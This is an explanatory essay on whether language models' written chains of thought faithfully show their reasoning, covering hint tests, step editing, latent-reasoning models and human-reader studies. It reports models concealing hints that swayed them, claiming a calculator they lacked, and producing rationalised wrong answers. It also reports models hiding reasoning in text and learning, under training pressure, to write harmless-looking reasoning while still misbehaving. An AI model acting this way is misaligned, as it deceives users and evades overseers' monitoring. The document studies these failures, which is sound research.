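A language model writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. If it writes "25 + 144 = 169" on the way to an answer, later computation can use that line. A chain of thought can therefore help produce the answer, unlike a post-hoc explanation, which the model writes after the answer.

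Designers of readable networks usually restrict what information the network can use to produce its answer. An independently trained concept bottleneck model calculates its answer only from named scores, and a Transformer Program only from named variables. A language model that writes a chain of thought has no such restriction. It can still draw on the question itself and on information in its internal values that it never puts into words. Developers train *reasoning models*, which write long chains of thought before they answer, largely by rewarding correct answers, and leaving something out of the text doesn't reduce that reward.

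### Editing the steps and planting hints

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a causal chain of thought from a faithful one. A chain of thought is causal if changing or removing its steps would change the answer. To be faithful, it must also state all the relevant steps the model took.

To test whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer, researchers edit the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Barez and colleagues give the example of finding the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. A typical chain of thought calculates 25 + 144 = 169, takes the square root to get 13, and adds 5 + 12 + 13 = 30. A researcher could change 169 to 196 and let the model continue from there. If the model relies on that line, it will take the square root of 196, which is 14, and answer 31. If it still answers 30, it may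 have got the 13 some other way, perhaps because 5, 12 and 13 appear together so often in its training data.

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude models by cutting their written reasoning short, inserting mistakes into it and rewording it. The effect on the answers varied substantially from task to task, according to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026). Barez and colleagues describe a case in which a model still gave 12 as the square root of 144 after the step "144 = 12 × 12" was deleted.

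An unchanged answer is hard to interpret, though. The model may never have used the line, or it may have used it but been able to reach the same answer without it. It may also have corrected an inserted mistake without mentioning it. Models do this with their own mistakes too. Barez and colleagues describe a model that calculates a triangle's hypotenuse as 16 and then adds 13 to the other two sides. The final answer is right, but a person who used 16 would get 33.

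Researchers can use hints to test whether a chain of thought leaves out something that influenced the model's answer. They ask a question twice, once with a hint that points to a particular answer, and keep the cases where the model switches to that answer. The hint presumably caused the switch, so they check whether the chain of thought mentions it.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023 in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models a few worked multiple-choice examples and reordered the options so that the right answer was always in the same place. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose the option in that place when answering a new question. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of reasoning tasks. The models wrote detailed arguments for their wrong answers and, according to Barez and colleagues, never mentioned the order of the options.

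### How often models mention a hint

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. Young reports that when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so length does not indicate that an explanation is complete. Chen and colleagues also rewarded models in training for answers that followed a hint. The models learned to use the hints but mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

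Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, the newest from early 2026. Each answered 498 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, first without a hint and then with each of six. The hints always pointed to a wrong option. Five of them consisted of added text, and these switched the answer to the suggested one 10,276 times, or in about a third of the runs. Young then used two methods to decide whether the chain of thought acknowledged the hint:

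| Hint | Switched answers | Acknowledged, Claude as judge | Acknowledged, keywords first |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose C in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes it is C | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden data in the question give C as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading program expects C | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got C from the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

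The two methods' results differ most for hints attributed to a professor. The keyword method counts any text with a phrase such as "the professor believes" as an acknowledgement, and sends only the remaining texts to a panel of three language models. The other method asked Claude Sonnet 4, in every case, whether the answer *depended* on the hint. A model might write, "The professor believes it's C, but let me check," and then argue for C as if the professor had made no difference. The keyword method would count that as an acknowledgement, but a stricter judge might not. Young compared the two methods with each other but not with human judgements, so we don't know which is more accurate.

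Some of the switches may also have been accidental. The sixth hint, which only moved the suggested option to first place, was followed by 186 switches. If 186 of the 650 switches after the "earlier conversation" hint were likewise unrelated to the hint, the rate of acknowledgement would rise from 35.5% to only about 50% of the remaining switches.

With Claude as judge, the rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained very little of the difference. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice its score in the study by Chen and colleagues. Young suggests that this was because the new hints were more explicit, the judge was more lenient, and the model may have changed since. A rate therefore depends on the hint and the judge as much as on the model.

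Whether a model acknowledges a hint also depends on the hint's content. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time, but helpful ones less than 2% of the time.

Reasoning models write their chain of thought separately from the final answer users see. In a rougher count based only on keywords, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young interprets the gap as systematic suppression, but a final answer to a multiple-choice question can be very short, and a keyword count doesn't show whether the model concealed the hint or just answered briefly. Either way, someone who reads only the final answer will usually miss the hint's influence.

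### Two routes to 95

Hint tests examine only a model's inputs and outputs. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced the internal steps that contributed to Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer when it added 36 and 59. They found that the model used several routes in parallel. One estimated the rough size of the total, much as a lookup table might for "something near 36 plus something near 60". Another worked out that the last digit must be 5, because 6 + 9 = 15. A total in the nineties that ends in 5 must be 95.

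When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in school of adding 6 and 9, carrying the one, and then adding the tens. That method works for every addition problem, but the model hadn't used it for this one.

Barez and colleagues use this as an example of a chain of thought that omits the model's shortcuts. But the model described its method only after it had answered, so the description was a post-hoc explanation and couldn't have affected the sum. The example is good evidence that a language model can be wrong about its own arithmetic, but weak evidence about the text a model writes while working out an answer.

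In the same study, when Claude calculated the square root of 0.64 in writing, its internal steps showed that it did compute the square root of 64. When it had to find the cosine of 23,423, it claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have, and it seems to have guessed. Barez and colleagues also describe a trigonometry problem with the hint "the answer is 4", for which a model invented arithmetic that ended in 4. All three texts look like ordinary working, so a reader couldn't tell from the text alone which one was faithful.

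### Is a chain of thought an explanation?

Barez and colleagues also require the steps of a faithful chain of thought to be sound, and they doubt that current models can reliably meet this standard. A transformer computes many things in parallel, but text is sequential, so a chain of thought describes at best one of several routes to the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites related evidence from researchers who examined models' internal values and found that some models settle on an answer early but keep writing out reasoning.

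Many researchers treat a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, as an explanation. Barez and colleagues estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers involving chains of thought present them as a way to interpret the model, including 17 of the 27 papers on autonomous systems. They recommend that people keep using chains of thought to communicate, but not rely on them as explanations without further checks.

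The opposing argument, which also starts from the architecture, is that the text must carry much of the computation when a task needs written steps. Amii's *Unreliable narrators* (2026) notes that writing out steps extends what a language model can compute. Each token passes through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps the model can do in sequence before it has to write something. Suppose that a ball is under one of three cups, someone swaps pairs of cups 60 times, and a model with 40 layers can follow one swap per layer. The model can't follow all 60 swaps in a single pass, so it has to write down an intermediate result, such as "after 40 swaps, the ball is under cup 2", and its final answer then depends on that line.

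This argument is sound, but it's hard to know which tasks need written steps. A model could work out the combined effect of each pair of swaps, then of each pair of pairs, and so on. Since 2⁶ = 64, six rounds would be enough for all 60 swaps, so the model could finish within its 40 layers. It might still write out the position after every swap because its training data contain that kind of explanation.

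Even when a model needs the text it writes to reach its answer, readers may not be able to see the reasoning in that text. Young cites work by Roger and Greenblatt showing that language models can encode reasoning in text in a way that human readers don't notice. The text would still contain the intermediate result, but not in the ordinary meaning of its words.

Barez and colleagues also point out that models sometimes do better on certain problems when they write meaningless filler, such as a row of dots, before answering. So an improvement from longer text doesn't prove that the words matter. The finding doesn't refute the argument about the cups, though. The dots give the model more positions at which to compute in parallel, but they can't carry an intermediate result from one step to the next because they are the same for every problem.

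Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to the hint tests. They argue that a chain of thought that omits a hint is incomplete, which is different from being unfaithful, since any short account of a transformer's computation has to leave things out. When they tested models on questions that require combining several facts, many of the chains of thought that failed the hint test counted as faithful on other measures, including more than half in some models. Models also mentioned hints much more often when they were allowed more tokens for reasoning.

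They are right that omitting one cause doesn't make the stated steps false, but it matters which cause is missing. Suppose a model chooses C because of the professor and never mentions her. Someone who reads its reasoning will expect it to choose C without her too, and that prediction is wrong in every case the hint test counts. Whether we call the text incomplete or unfaithful, it doesn't explain the choice.

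However, a hint gives the model an answer it can copy, so hint tests cover the situations where written steps are least necessary. A low score on these tests is weak evidence about the steps written for a long calculation. If the model couldn't do a calculation without writing it out, the text is probably a fair guide to the steps, though not to why the model chose that method. The text is much weaker evidence of how the model made a quick choice between four options.

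Designers can also have the model write a program, as VisProg does. Young describes a method by Lyu and colleagues in which ordinary software then runs the program, so the written steps must be the ones that produced the answer. But the program can still be wrong, and the method doesn't work for questions that can't be expressed as a program.

Young cites Baker and colleagues, who argued that a chain of thought can be highly informative for catching bad behaviour even when it isn't strictly faithful. They also found, as Barez and colleagues report, that when training penalised suspicious reasoning, models learned to write harmless-looking text while continuing to misbehave. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that overseers were less able to detect misbehaviour from its chain of thought.

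### Reasoning in hidden vectors

If a model can take more steps before it has to write anything, fewer tasks will need written steps. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's Astra uses looped transformers, which run the same layers several times. Several AI safety experts were alarmed, mainly because they feared other companies would adopt the technique and take it further, until models' reasoning became completely opaque.

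Some research models replace the written steps altogether. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) describes *continuous-thought* models, which feed a list of numbers back into the network where an ordinary model would feed back a word:

eₜ₊₁ = g(hₜ)

Here hₜ is the model's internal state at the last position after step t, and g either leaves it unchanged or applies a learned transformation. The result eₜ₊₁ is the next input. After a set number of these steps, the model starts writing its answer in words. A vector of several thousand numbers can hold far more information than a token, which carries at most log₂ 100,000 ≈ 17 bits when the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens.

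Researchers have sometimes found readable steps in these vectors. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) examined two leading models that reason in this way. On logic problems, the models almost always gave the same answer without the hidden steps, so those steps contained little reasoning to explain. When the hidden steps mattered, the researchers could decode the expected solution from them in up to 65–93% of the problems the models answered correctly.

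They also developed a way to find and verify a solution in the vectors without knowing it in advance. This worked for most of the correct answers but only a minority of the wrong ones. The method could therefore help flag unreliable answers, but it often won't show why a model made a mistake.

*What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) gives the model a dedicated decoder that turns its hidden steps into text. For about half of the questions, the decoded text contained every intermediate result in the right order. The researchers also changed questions to alter one intermediate value. The decoded text usually showed the new value, and the answer changed to match it much more often than in earlier models. This is better evidence than decoding alone because it tests whether the readable steps and the answer change together. But changing the question changes the model's whole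 input, so the model could still have reached the answer without using the decoded steps.

*Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026), which covers models with up to 8 billion parameters, reports a more optimistic finding that a simple linear map can reconstruct the written steps from the hidden vectors with high fidelity. *Latent Thinking Optimization* (2025) studied another kind of hidden reasoning by decoding a model's state after each step of a simple arithmetic problem. Before a correct answer, the right digit appeared among the likely candidates around the middle of the process and then rose to first place, while before a wrong answer the candidates tended to fluctuate or drift.

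A decoder can also add things of its own. *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (2026) found that its decoder sometimes replaced "Eliza" with "Ethan" or "meters" with "miles". The paper dismisses these errors as trivial because the mathematical logic and the answers were correct, but they show that the decoder fills gaps with plausible text. It might also make up a reasonable-looking step, which would be much harder to notice.

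These models' hidden steps are probably easier to read than hidden reasoning has to be, because the models are trained on written reasoning. Coconut, one of the best-known designs, starts with written chains of thought and gradually replaces parts of them with vectors. CODI learns to compress written reasoning into vectors. This training helps explain why researchers can recover the written steps. A model that learned to reason in vectors without written examples might use steps that don't correspond to any sentence.

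### Can readers tell which sentences mattered?

Even if a chain of thought affects the answer, readers may misunderstand how. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people can tell which sentences in a chain of thought influence later ones. They used reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B had written for 15 easy arithmetic problems. To find out what a sentence depended on, they deleted one earlier sentence and had the model write the later sentence again. If the later sentence's meaning changed, it had depended on the deleted one.

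Eighty people with at least a bachelor's degree then answered 50 questions each. In each question, they saw a target sentence and four earlier ones, and picked the one whose removal would change the target. As a hint, they also saw the start of the sentence the model wrote in place of the target.

Participants chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. Nobody scored above 48%. Taking longer over a question didn't help, and neither did a scientific background or frequent use of AI. On 25 of the questions, at least half the participants agreed on an answer, but that answer was right only 40% of the time.

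The average combines two different results. People scored 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning but 20.9% on Qwen's, and the Qwen score is worse than guessing. There were only about 25 questions about each model's reasoning, so the choice of questions may explain some of the gap. But the below-chance score suggests that something in Qwen's text led people to choose the wrong sentences.

One question helps to explain why the task is so hard. James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The earlier sentence that mattered was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without it, the model began its next sentence with "So first, maybe I should find". A sensible reader would pick the earlier sentence that mentions 60 metres, but deleting that one made no difference, presumably because the number is also in the original problem.

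That is a change in how the model organised its text, and the model would probably have reached the right total, 540 metres, either way. The low scores therefore show that readers can't tell what influences a model's writing from one sentence to the next. Readers may still understand how the arithmetic leads to the answer, but Levy and colleagues didn't test this. Their result matters most to people who read a chain of thought as a record of what influenced the model, as an investigator might after an accident.

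### Clearer models and missed mistakes

A more direct test of insight would show people a chain of thought and ask them to predict the model's answers to related questions. Such experiments seem to be rare. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018; published 2021) provides the best evidence on whether readable steps help people predict a model, though its experiments used a much simpler system than a language model.

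Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model that multiplied each feature of an apartment by a weight and added up the results. Some people saw a version with two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others saw one with eight. Half of each group could see the weights. Everyone saw the same apartments and predicted prices, so any difference in their behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

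In the first experiment, 1,250 people guessed the model's prediction before seeing it. Those who could see the two weights did best, as we would expect, but those who could see all eight did worst, worse even than people who saw no weights. All the groups had seen ten practice examples, which seem to have been a better guide than eight numbers to multiply and add. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, but a second experiment with 750 new people gave the same result.

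Being able to predict the model's output didn't help people use it. On ordinary apartments, the model was more accurate on average than the participants, so they would have done better to follow it closely. But people who saw the simple, clear version followed it no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature version with hidden weights.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, however few bedrooms there were, so its price was far too high. People who were shown the model's weights corrected the price less than people who weren't, even though they could see the weight for bathrooms. The second experiment gave the same result. This finding depends mostly on a single invented apartment. On a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people in all the groups stayed about equally close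 to the model's price.

This is probably because the weights took up people's attention. In the third experiment, people estimated the price of every apartment before they learned anything about the model, and those who then saw the weights corrected its mistakes better than those who saw them in the first two experiments. In the fourth, some participants saw a note that the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights almost disappeared.
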